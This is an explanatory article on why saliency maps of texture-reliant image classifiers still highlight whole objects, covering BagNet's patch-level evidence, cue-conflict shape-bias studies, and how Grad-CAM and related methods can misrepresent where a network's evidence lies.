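# Why saliency maps of texture-reliant models still highlight the whole object

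## What a saliency map records, and what shape, texture and colour reliance mean

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a grid of numbers covering an image, each estimating how much its location mattered to a model's answer. Researchers compute these maps mainly for image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, and often use them to check whether a classifier relies on the right part of the picture.

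Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa "cat", and its saliency map has high values all over the cat and low values on the sofa. The classifier may have used the cat's outline, with the ears, back and tail in their usual places. Or it may have used only the fur, which fills the same outline, in which case it might well label a cushion with a tabby-patterned cover "cat" too. Because the highlighted area is cat-shaped either way, a person looking at the map can easily conclude that the classifier used the shape.

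### Class scores and the maps that come from them

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers that apply small learned filters at every position. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The last layer of such a network gives one raw score per class, known as the logit, which measures the evidence for that class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores S into probabilities that add up to one:

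P(c) = exp(S(c)) / (sum of exp(S(k)) over all classes k)

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave one photograph of a cat scores of 71.1% for tabby cat, 17.3% for grey fox and 3.3% for Siamese cat. This output does not identify any place in the image or any property of the animal.

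An attribution method works back from the output to the image and produces a saliency map for one class. Many of these methods start from the logit, the class's raw score, and ignore the probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of rival classes fall. For example, if the scores are 5 for cat, 3 for fox and 1 for dog, softmax gives cat about 87%. If the fox score drops to 1, cat rises to about 96%, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores for this reason.

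The saliency map estimates how strongly a class's score responds to a small change in each pixel. A pixel in a colour photograph has three values, for red, green and blue, so the calculation gives three sensitivities per pixel. The map keeps only the largest and doesn't record which colour channel it came from.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), one of the best-known attribution methods, discards more information. It adds up the responses of the channels in a network's last convolutional layer, with a weight for each channel. Each channel responds to some learned pattern. For VGG, another standard network, this gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each holding one number, which software then stretches over the photograph. One channel may respond to fur and another to the tips of ears, and when both contribute to the same cell, the sum doesn't show how much came from each.

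A saliency map records one number per location, but not the kind of feature the model found there. A high value can come from a contour, a surface pattern or a patch of orange.

Selvaraju and colleagues ran into this limit with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their Grad-CAM map for the class "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, but they call it "unclear" from the map why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They attribute this to the coarse grid and multiply the map by a second, pixel-level one, which makes stripes, pointed ears and eyes stand out. The combined map narrows the possible reasons, but it highlights both a surface pattern (the stripes) and parts with a form (the ears and eyes). A highlighted ear may still have influenced the prediction through its contour, colour or fur.

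A higher-resolution saliency map still does not show which property of the highlighted region the model used. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, discuss a map for the prediction "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the model relied on their colour, their shape, or both. Achtibat and colleagues say that attribution maps answer the "where" question and leave the "what" question to the user. Fel (2024) makes the same distinction in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explanation methods for vision models.

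A saliency map may also depend little on the class. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a Siberian husky for which the maps of evidence for "husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. This fault varies from method to method, and the Grad-CAM map that left out the dog did not have it. But even a map that separated the classes perfectly would have only one number per location, and as Rudin points out, a user who knows where a network looks still does not know what it does with that part of the image.

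### Shape, texture and colour

A cue is any property of an image that helps to tell one class from another. Four kinds matter here.

Global shape is an object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts. A solid black silhouette of a bear has almost nothing but global shape, and people recognise it easily. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, print such a silhouette next to a cut-up, scrambled photograph of a bear. The silhouette is far easier to recognise, even though the scrambled photograph keeps the fur and the background.

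Local shape means the contours and small parts visible within a limited patch of the image, such as the pointed tip of a cat's ear. Two objects can have the same global shape but different local shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of an iPod and a comic book, which are both rectangles but have quite different parts inside.

Texture is a repeating, fine-grained surface pattern. Kim and colleagues give the example of honeycomb, which is recognisable from even a small piece.

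Colour is the information in an image's hues, regardless of where they lie or what pattern they form. Cutting up a photograph of a lemon and shuffling the pieces leaves the yellow unchanged.

The border between texture and local shape depends on scale. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, which means roughly that the statistics are the same in every part of the region. A single bottle does not meet this definition because its neck differs from its base, but they count a wall of bottles as a texture. Similarly, one stripe on a tabby cat is a contour, while twenty side by side form a pattern. Researchers can therefore agree on what a network does and still disagree on whether to call it texture use.

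These cues also share locations. A pixel in the middle of the cat's flank lies inside the outline, forms part of the fur pattern and has a colour. A high saliency value there is compatible with a model that uses any of the three, so it shows where the cue is but not which cue it is. Ordinary photographs do not help to separate shape from texture because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the two are highly correlated in natural images. For example, a cat's outline nearly always contains cat fur.

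### Reliance and preference

To find out which cue a model uses, researchers change the image and see how the model's answer changes. Patch shuffling cuts an image into square tiles and shuffles them, which destroys the arrangement of parts but keeps most of the surface detail. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Texture suppression uses a filter to smooth away fine surface detail while leaving the main edges roughly in place.

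Feature reliance and cue preference are different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Feature reliance is how much a model's accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue, and researchers measure it by removing that cue. Cue preference is which cue decides the model's answer when two cues point to different classes, and researchers measure it with cue-conflict images.

For reliance, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use a score which they call relative accuracy. In their comparison across datasets they calculate it as

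(A_sup − A_chance) / (A_orig − A_chance)

where A_orig is the accuracy on the original images, A_sup is the accuracy after the researchers suppress a cue, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than a guess. Take a classifier with 16 classes, where guessing gives 6.25%. If it gets 90% of the original images right and 48% of the smoothed ones, its relative accuracy is about 0.5, so half of its advantage over guessing disappeared along with the texture.

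The usual measure of a model's preference for shape over texture is the shape bias, n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of cue-conflict images for which the model names the class of the shape and n_t is the number for which it names the class of the texture. Images for which the model names a third class are left out, so the score doesn't show how often the model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues compare a model that names the shape class in 8% of cases and the texture class in 2% with a model that reaches 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, although the first barely recognises either cue and the second recognises one or the other every time. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) note in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the score rises when a model gets better at shape, but also when it merely gets worse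 at texture.

A classifier can strongly prefer a cue that it relies on very little. For example, a classifier might recognise a cat equally well from its outline alone or its fur alone. Its accuracy doesn't drop if only the fur is smoothed away or only the outline is scrambled, so its reliance on each cue is low. Shape and texture conflict in an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. If the texture detector's output is slightly stronger than the outline detector's, the classifier will always label such images "elephant", and its shape bias will be zero. Burgert and colleagues make the general point that a model may favour a cue in a conflict because the cue is salient there, without depending on it in ordinary images.

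The rest of the argument about saliency maps concerns reliance. Someone reading a heatmap of an ordinary cat photograph wants to know what the classifier needed to get that photograph right, and the photograph has no conflicting texture such as elephant skin. However, relative accuracy is an average over many images, while a saliency map describes one image, so a model that generally relies on texture may have used something else for that cat.

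### The claim about object-focused maps

An object-focused map is a saliency map whose high values fall on the object and not on the background. We should expect a texture-reliant model to produce such maps, because texture and colour extend over the whole surface of an object. An object-focused map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses shape.

An object-focused saliency map is weak evidence that a classifier relies on shape, because evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 out of 100 shape-reliant classifiers give an object-focused map for a cat photograph, and that 85 out of 100 texture-reliant classifiers do too. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally probable should, after seeing such a map, raise the probability of shape reliance from 50% to about 51%. The real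 rates depend on the model and the attribution method. The map is much better evidence about whether the classifier used the background. A classifier that recognises cats by the sofas they sit on would often give a map with high values on the sofa, and Rudin grants that saliency maps can help to determine which parts of an image a classifier leaves out.

Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) inferred attention to shape from saliency maps in *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*. They trained one network on ImageNet plus a copy of ImageNet with much of the texture filtered out, and compared it with a network trained on ImageNet alone. The first network's Grad-CAM maps covered a larger area and included the outlines of objects, which they took to suggest that it attends less to texture and more to "overall holistic shape". They took the second network's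 narrower maps as a sign of attention to texture. Their conclusion about the first network may be correct, given how they trained it. But a bird's plumage extends to its outline, so a network that collected evidence from plumage all over the body would also produce a wide map that includes the outline.

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary ImageNet networks rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues found a strong texture bias, whereas Burgert and colleagues find that the networks depend mainly on local shape. The claim about saliency maps requires only that some models rely on texture, or at least do not use global shape, so it does not depend on which side is right.

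Such models exist. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier that uses only small patches of the image and ignores where each patch lies. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard input image, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images. A patch of that size can contain an eye or the tip of an ear, so BagNet may use local shape as well as texture, but it has no access to the outline of a whole cat. Burgert and colleagues themselves report heavy texture reliance in networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where many classes, such as farmland, have no characteristic outline. In their class-by-class results for an ImageNet network, texture reliance was also unusually high for some objects with clear outlines, including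 the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the American alligator.

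## How texture evidence adds up over an object's surface

BagNet, which classifies images using only small patches and ignores where they lie, is the clearest case of texture producing an object-shaped map. For most networks, a saliency map is an estimate that varies with the attribution method. BagNet's heatmap consists of the numbers the network averages to reach its answer, so anyone can check the map by averaging its cells.

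### How BagNet computes a class score

BagNet revives an older technique called bag of features. The name comes from text analysis, where a "bag of words" records how often each word occurs in a document and discards the order. A bag-of-features classifier likewise counts small image fragments and ignores their positions. Before deep learning, the best of these classifiers had the correct ImageNet class among their top five answers for up to 75% of images. Brendel and Bethge kept the counting but had a neural network learn how to describe the fragments.

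BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Many of ResNet-50's filters cover 3 by 3 positions, so each of them combines information from neighbouring positions. A unit late in the network therefore responds to a large area of the image, called its receptive field. BagNet replaces most of these filters with ones that cover a single position, which limits the receptive field of the last layer to 9 by 9, 17 by 17 or 33 by 33 pixels, depending on the version.

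For each patch of that size, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, h(i), which describes patch number i. A linear classifier multiplies this list by a fixed list of weights for each class, w(c), and adds a constant, b(c):

s(i, c) = w(c) · h(i) + b(c)

Every patch now has a score for every class. The logit for the whole image is the plain average over all N patches:

S(c) = (1/N) × (sum of s(i, c) over all patches i)

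The classifier applies the same weights to every patch and scores each one separately, so a patch of tabby fur gets the same score wherever it lies in the picture and whatever lies next to it. Placing each score at the location of its patch gives the heatmap for class c, and the average of that heatmap is the logit. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) describes how to compute the map in practice. The network normally averages the lists h(i) first and then applies the classifier to the average. Applying the classifier first gives one score per patch and leaves the logit unchanged, because both operations are linear.

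Shrinking the patches from 33 to 17 pixels lowers BagNet's top-five accuracy from 87.6% to 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for image classification in 2012. Doshi and colleagues list top-one accuracy, which counts only the model's first answer, as 61.3% for 33-pixel patches, 55.1% for 17 and 41.4% for 9. A 9-pixel patch covers less than 0.2% of a standard input image, yet averaging the scores from such patches picks the right class out of 1,000 for about two images in five.

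Brendel and Bethge published the heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test images and observed that "most evidence lies around the shapes of objects", such as a crib or a pair of paddles. In pictures of animals, eyes and legs were important, while the forest behind a deer contributed almost no evidence. A classifier that recognised objects by their outlines would produce maps that fit the same description. But BagNet only has access to fragments of the outline. A patch on the deer's edge, for example, contains a short piece of contour and some coat, and how the patches join up into a deer does not affect the answer.

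### A cat on a grid

An invented example shows why the map is still cat-shaped. A 6 by 6 grid divides a photograph into 36 patches. Twelve patches show cat fur, and each scores 3 for "cat". The other 24 show a sofa and score 0. The left heatmap is for the original photograph, with the cat's head at the left, its tail at the right and two legs below. The right heatmap is for the same photograph after someone has shuffled the patches.

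```
Original            Shuffled
0 0 0 0 0 3         3 0 0 0 3 0
3 3 0 0 0 3         0 0 3 0 0 3
0 3 3 3 3 0         0 3 0 0 3 3
0 3 0 0 3 0         0 0 0 3 0 0
0 3 0 0 3 0         3 0 0 0 0 3
0 0 0 0 0 0         0 3 0 3 0 0
```

The logit is 12 × 3 / 36 = 1 for the original picture and also 1 for the shuffled one, because the average uses the same 36 numbers. The classifier is equally confident in both, but its map of the shuffled picture is a scatter of dots. The cat shape in the map on the left therefore comes from the photograph, where the fur follows the cat's body.

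Adding a second cat of the same size to the original picture brings the fur to 24 cells and doubles the logit to 2. If the score of a rival class stays the same, the odds of "cat" against that class rise by a factor of about 2.7 (e, because softmax uses exponentials). A kitten that filled only two cells would give a logit of 0.17. For a model of this kind, the evidence for a class is the score per patch multiplied by the share of the picture the texture covers.

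Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture containing only five unconnected wheels. It would provide a classifier of this type with more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle would, because the classifier applies no penalty for the missing frame and saddle.

They also ran an experiment on BagNet-33 which suggests that classification depends largely on how much of the image contains evidence for a class. They replaced every patch score above a threshold with 1 and every score below it with 0, so the logit for a class became the fraction of the image's patches that passed the threshold. For certain thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original.

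The grid leaves out the overlap between real BagNet patches, which Rosenzweig and colleagues note. Shuffling an image also moves tiles of pixels, not patch scores, so a patch that straddles two tiles covers two unrelated pieces of the picture after the shuffle, with an artificial seam between them. In a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 equal tiles, a 33-pixel patch has 192 possible positions along each side, and only 96 of them keep it within one tile. Across both dimensions, three quarters of all positions cross a seam. For 9-pixel patches the share is about a fifth. Shuffling the tiles can therefore change BagNet's score, even though the model does not use the arrangement of its patches.

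The joins between tiles could also help a patch-based model if they carried hints about the whole object. Doshi and colleagues tested this with pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair consist of the same 16 tiles, but arranged to show different objects, for example a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly, and guessing would succeed in fewer than 2% of pairs. The three BagNets scored 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5% for patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels, so the joins helped them very little.

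### Whether ordinary networks add evidence in the same way

Part of the formula also holds for standard networks. Many of them, including ResNet-50, end by averaging the lists of features from all cells of the last grid (global average pooling) and passing the result to one linear classifier. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, shows that the logit of such a network is exactly the mean of the logits the classifier would give to each cell separately. The derivation is the same as for BagNet.

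*This actually looks like that* (2024) gives a receptive field of 427 by 427 pixels for a ResNet-50, which is larger than the standard input image. A cell over the cat's flank could therefore contribute evidence that depends on the ears, so a high score there would not prove that the flank's fur produced it. The sum over the grid's cells is exact, but unlike BagNet's, it does not divide the decision among separate pieces of the photograph.

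Karjauv tested how independently the cells behave by covering parts of ImageNet photographs and comparing the scores of individual cells. With a ResNet-50, 33.7% of the cells that overlapped the object's bounding box had the correct class as their top answer, and 33.5% did when he covered everything outside the box, so the evidence on the object hardly depended on the surroundings. About two thirds of these cells favoured some other class, so the cat grid is only a rough picture. However, a bounding box includes corners of background, and a cell may add evidence for "cat" without ranking it first.

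The networks he tested that use self-attention, which lets every part of an image exchange information with distant parts, behaved differently. In about 90% of images, at least one background cell in these networks predicted the object's class. When the object was covered, this fell to between 36% and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background came from the object. For a ResNet-50, which is convolutional, the figures were 34.5% and 28.7%. The idea that evidence stays on the surface where it arises therefore fits convolutional networks better.

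Averaging weakens the evidence for small objects, like the kitten in two cells. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that many classifiers get wrong, a ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of images correctly, but the correct class scored highest in at least one cell for 38.9% of images. Although requiring only one correct cell is lenient, the gap fits Karjauv's explanation that strong evidence in a few cells disappears in the average.

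Brendel and Bethge tested more directly whether ordinary networks depend on how features are arranged. They used a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with the same feature statistics as a photograph but does not keep the features in place. A dog, for example, becomes a jumble of dog-like fragments. Many of the resulting images are very hard for people to recognise, yet VGG-16 scored 79.4% on them, compared with 90.1% on the original photographs. This is good evidence that VGG-16 needs little global shape. However, the test may favour the network, because the algorithm matches the statistics of a network's own hidden layers and so preserves the kind of information such a network computes. The result does not extend to ResNet or DenseNet networks, because the algorithm does not work for them, for reasons that nobody fully understood at the time.

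A second test works for any network. If evidence simply adds up, then covering two distant parts of an image should lower the logit by the sum of what each part costs when covered alone. For an image x, with patches far enough apart:

S(x) − S(x with all the patches covered) = sum over the patches of [S(x) − S(x with that patch covered)]

If covering the front wheel of a bicycle and covering the back wheel each lower an additive model's logit by 2, covering both lowers it by 4. If a model needs only one visible wheel to recognise a bicycle, covering either wheel alone might not lower the logit at all, while covering both might lower it a lot. The two sides of the equation would then differ.

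Brendel and Bethge divided images into square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which covers about a quarter of the picture. They did this one patch at a time and then all at once, and calculated the correlation between the sum of the separate effects and the combined effect. For BagNet the two are equal by construction. VGG-16 came close, with few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. A high correlation shows that the two quantities rise and fall together, but not that they are equal. The correlation would still be perfect if covering all the patches together always had exactly half the summed effect.

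Hiding the 100 small squares that BagNet-33's heatmaps ranked highest, about 13% of the image, lowered a ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.29. Hiding the squares chosen by the best of four attribution methods applied to the ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.38. BagNet, which cannot use the arrangement of image parts, thus found the places that mattered to the ResNet-50 better than these methods did. The ResNet-50 might still combine what it finds there in ways that BagNet cannot.

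In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) trained a ResNet-50 only on crops of 96 by 96 pixels, giving each crop the label of its whole photograph, however little of the object it contained. This network reached 72.4% on ImageNet when they averaged its scores over all the patches of an image. Judged by eye, its heatmaps were nearly the same as those of a standard ResNet-50 trained on whole images, and they remained similar in examples where the two networks gave different answers. However, to draw the maps, they fed both networks isolated patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the maps could not have shown whether the standard network uses spatial arrangement when it sees the whole image.

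The wolf-and-elephant images do test for such use. A ResNet-50 named both images correctly in 16.7% of pairs, better than BagNet but still poor. A transformer (a network built from self-attention) trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size class trained on images paired with text, scored 77.8%, although the two transformers were within two percentage points of each other on ImageNet. One version of DINOv2, which learned from images without any labels, scored 61.1%. The additive account is therefore a fair approximation for VGG-16, a rougher one for ResNet-50, and a poor one for several recent models. Doshi and colleagues generated all their images as black paintings on a grey background, so some of a model's failures may reflect the unfamiliar style.

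### Why a larger surface counts for more

If evidence adds up over a surface, a cue that covers more of the image should influence the answer more, even in an ordinary network. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this first with artificial pictures. They drew four coloured circles, three shapes and three textured patches, and trained ResNet-18 networks on classes that each combined two of these features, such as a blue circle with a plus sign. Either feature was enough to identify the class. They then paired features from different classes and recorded which class the network chose.

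Wolff and Wolff found that networks preferred features in proportion to the number of pixels they filled. When they swapped the sizes, so that the largest features became the smallest, the preferences reversed. When the features were the same size, the networks showed no general preference for colour, texture or shape.

In the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, the texture covers the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. An image with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant has elephant skin in the background too. Wolff and Wolff made the background white, so that the texture remained only inside the object, and then also shrank the object. They used the same trained ResNet-50 throughout, so only the test images changed.

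| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answered with the shape's class | Answered with the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Background white | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| Background white, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| Background white, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the shape bias and the share of images that the network assigned to either cue, both of which Wolff and Wolff report. They show whether the shape bias changed because of shape answers or texture answers. White backgrounds tripled the number of shape answers, which explains the first jump in shape bias. Halving the object's size added only a few shape answers and removed two thirds of the texture answers. At quarter size, both kinds of answers fell, although the shape bias still rose a little.

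Shrinking an object weakens its texture evidence more than its contour evidence because its surface area falls faster than the length of its outline. A square object 100 pixels wide has a surface of 10,000 pixels and an outline of 400. Halving its width cuts the surface to a quarter, or 2,500 pixels, but the outline only to half, or 200. The smaller object may also have a blurrier texture, since fine patterns disappear when an image shrinks, and this would weaken the texture evidence further.

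White backgrounds remove texture, but they also make the object's outline stand out sharply. Wolff and Wolff's results allow a partial check of this effect. When they placed the masked objects on a landscape, the shape bias was 55.2%, so most of the rise from 21.4% remains without a plain white background.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, also found that networks chose shape over texture more often when the texture covered less of the picture. They borrowed a test from child psychology that shows a reference object, a second object with the same shape and a third with the same texture. Instead of asking the network for a class, they measured which of the two was closer to the reference in its internal representation. When texture covered the whole picture, a standard ResNet-50 chose the same-shape object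 in about 2% of trials, and this rose to slightly more than half as they faded the background to white. When they shrank the objects to a fifth of their size, every model they tested chose shape in at least 90% of trials. They suggest that a larger surface shows a larger and more detailed piece of texture, and that receptive fields covering less of a large object could also explain the result.

One exception was a self-supervised ResNet-50, which chose shape more often as objects grew when the test used unfamiliar shapes and textures. Untrained networks also chose shape quite often when the objects occupied the same position, which suggests that overlapping pixels account for part of the effect. To rule this out, Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, and the models still chose shape more often than chance at every size.

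Factors other than area also matter. Geirhos and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both filled silhouettes with a texture and left the background plain, and texture still influenced classification more than shape did. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference between those results and their own to contours inside the object, such as the edges of a cat's eyes, which their images retain and filled silhouettes lack.

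The exact percentages may also be somewhat unreliable, because Kim and colleagues found that the original cue-conflict images are often hard to read. Across the convolutional networks they tested, the top prediction among all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. People agreed well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. Comparisons between rows of the table are more reliable than any single row, because the network and the source images are the same in every row. All of these figures measure cue preference rather than feature reliance.

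### Colour, and patterns that cover only a part

Colour spreads over a surface even more evenly than texture. A patch must contain a few hairs to show fur, but every pixel of a lemon's skin is yellow. In the additive model, a classifier that relies on yellow gives nearly the same score to each patch of the lemon and a low score to a grey table, so its heatmap is a filled lemon shape. In Wolff and Wolff's artificial pictures, larger coloured circles had more influence, as did larger textures and shapes.

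The total evidence from a cue is the area it covers multiplied by the evidence at each location, which depends on how reliably the cue goes with the class. When Wolff and Wolff varied the hue of a coloured circle from picture to picture, the networks relied on it less. When they shifted one class's blue towards another class's green, both colours lost influence. Low reliability may also explain why BagNet ignored the forest behind the deer, although a forest can fill most of a photograph. Forests appear behind many kinds of animal, so a patch of forest does little to distinguish a deer from other animals.

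A pattern that appears on only one part of an object gives a partial map. Suppose the cat on the grid has plain fur except for rings on its tail, and the classifier has learned to use only the rings. The tail fills two of the 36 cells. At 3 points each, they produce a logit of 0.17, and they would need 18 points each to reach 1. Either way, the heatmap has two bright cells at the edge of the animal and nothing on the body. Brendel and Bethge found real cases of this when they searched for the patches with the most evidence for each class. BagNet identified flamingos by their beaks, which also led it to mistake other birds, such as storks, for flamingos. It identified grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck.

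A cue may also lie outside the object. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, by fingers in front of a greenish background. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a BagNet with 17-pixel patches to decide whether street scenes contained a car, and it was right for 97% of test images. They then searched for patches that scored very highly for "car" where the dataset's pixel-by-pixel labels showed no car. Many came from buildings, vegetation and rubbish bins, and edges were common among them. Such a model's heatmap has bright spots beside the cars as well as on them.

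## How attribution methods turn that evidence into an object-shaped map

BagNet's heatmap shows exactly where its evidence lies, but researchers have to estimate this for most other classifiers. The common attribution methods start from a network's last feature maps, its gradients, or its outputs on partly covered images. Each method discards information about the feature at some step.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

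The last convolutional layer produces one small grid of activations per channel. Class activation mapping (CAM) adds these grids, weighting each channel by its importance for the class. It takes the weights from the classifier, so it only works for networks that end in global average pooling followed by one linear classifier. Grad-CAM calculates the weights from gradients instead, so it works with almost any convolutional network.

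Let S(c) be the logit for class c, A(k, i, j) the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first finds how much the logit would rise if the activation in each cell rose slightly, and averages the result over all cells to get one weight per channel:

a(k) = (1/Z) × (sum of ∂S(c)/∂A(k, i, j) over all cells)

It then adds up the weighted channels in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

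map(i, j) = max(0, sum of a(k) × A(k, i, j) over all channels k)

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values to keep only features that raise the class score. They also found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and located objects less well.

Summing over channels hides which feature was present in a cell. If a fur channel and an ear channel each have a weight of 0.5, a cell with activations of 4 for fur and 0 for ear gets a value of 2, and so does a cell with those activations reversed. Contributions of 6 and −4 also add up to 2. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so for a grid of 49 cells the method reduces 100,352 activations to 49 numbers.

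The grid has 49 cells because the network halves the image's resolution five times. *Contrast-Oriented Deep Neural Networks for Salient Object Detection* (2018) describes these steps in a ResNet-101, and ResNet-50 has the same five. The resulting grid is 1/32 the width of the input, so a photograph 224 pixels wide gives a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell spans 32 by 32 pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the map has the resolution of the layer it comes from, and software enlarges it for display.

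Such a grid can barely separate an object's outline from the surface inside it. A square object 64 pixels wide that lines up exactly with the grid fills 2 by 2 cells, and each contains part of the outline. At 96 pixels, or 43% of the width of the photograph, one of the object's nine cells lies wholly inside the outline. At 128 pixels, four of sixteen do. A cat's legs and tail are rarely that wide. Even an interior cell may respond to the outline, because the receptive fields in a ResNet-50 extend far beyond the cell's own square.

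Enlarging the map blurs it further. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, blends values between neighbouring cell centres, so a single active cell surrounded by zeros becomes a soft blob about 64 pixels wide, and a row of active cells merges into a smooth band. A map of a cat's outline and a map of its fur can both become a rounded patch over the cat.

Several newer methods produce finer maps. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) multiplies the enlarged coarse map by activations from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and repeats this layer by layer. This locates the evidence more precisely, but the method still adds up the channels at every layer, so the map does not show whether a highlighted strip of the cat's back counted because of its contour or its fur.

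### Maps that cover what the network cannot see

Averaging the gradients causes a separate error. Suppose a channel that responds to fur has an activation of 4 in both of its cells, but the rest of the network does not use the right-hand cell. The gradient is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Grad-CAM averages these to a weight of 0.5 and gives both cells a value of 2, although the right-hand cell had no influence.

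Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this error and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell. In the example, this gives 4 and 0. They prove that for a network with one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the values in a HiResCAM map are the contributions that add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

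Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that makes the error easy to see. They trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet and kept the weights connecting the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in its last grid to the classifier at zero. The remaining rows still respond to much of the picture below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no influence on the classification. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

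They then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. One set joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and the other consisted of generated images of one animal on top of another. To measure activity in the strip, they took the square root of the sum of the map's squared values there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the first set and 21.6% on the second. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part but still gave a good deal of weight to an animal that could not have affected the answer. Another method, EigenCAM, scored 51.7% and 55.8%, no better than an even map.

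HiResCAM scored zero on both sets, but it errs in the other direction because its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the picture, including a large area that the network does use.

Grad-CAM highlights the hidden animal because the convolutional layers still respond to it. A channel that detects fur is active wherever there is fur, and Grad-CAM gives that channel the same weight at every position. If the channel matters for the visible cat, its activations on the hidden cat appear in the map too. The map therefore partly shows where the network detects a feature, even where that feature doesn't contribute to the answer.

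Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about the effect in a simpler network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. They disconnect the lower half of the picture and show that, if the network has more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value is positive at any location whose patch is not completely black. The experiment with the trained network is stronger evidence, because in the simpler network the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average is positive only because Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero.

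The error does not arise in a standard ResNet if the map comes from the last convolutional layer. Global average pooling weights all cells equally, so the gradient for a channel is the same in every cell and averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for such networks. A ResNet-50 can therefore produce an object-shaped map without this error, because the fur covers the cat.

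For other networks, Grad-CAM's averaging can make maps look more like the object. Draelos and Carin showed crowdworkers 250 pairs of maps from a modified ResNet-34, one by Grad-CAM and one by HiResCAM, and asked five people per pair which map was more focused on the named object. The judgements favoured Grad-CAM for 18 of the 20 classes, all except buses and potted plants. For sofas, 80% favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Most of the Grad-CAM maps were also larger and rounder. By the proof, however, the HiResCAM maps were the accurate ones, because this network had a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer.

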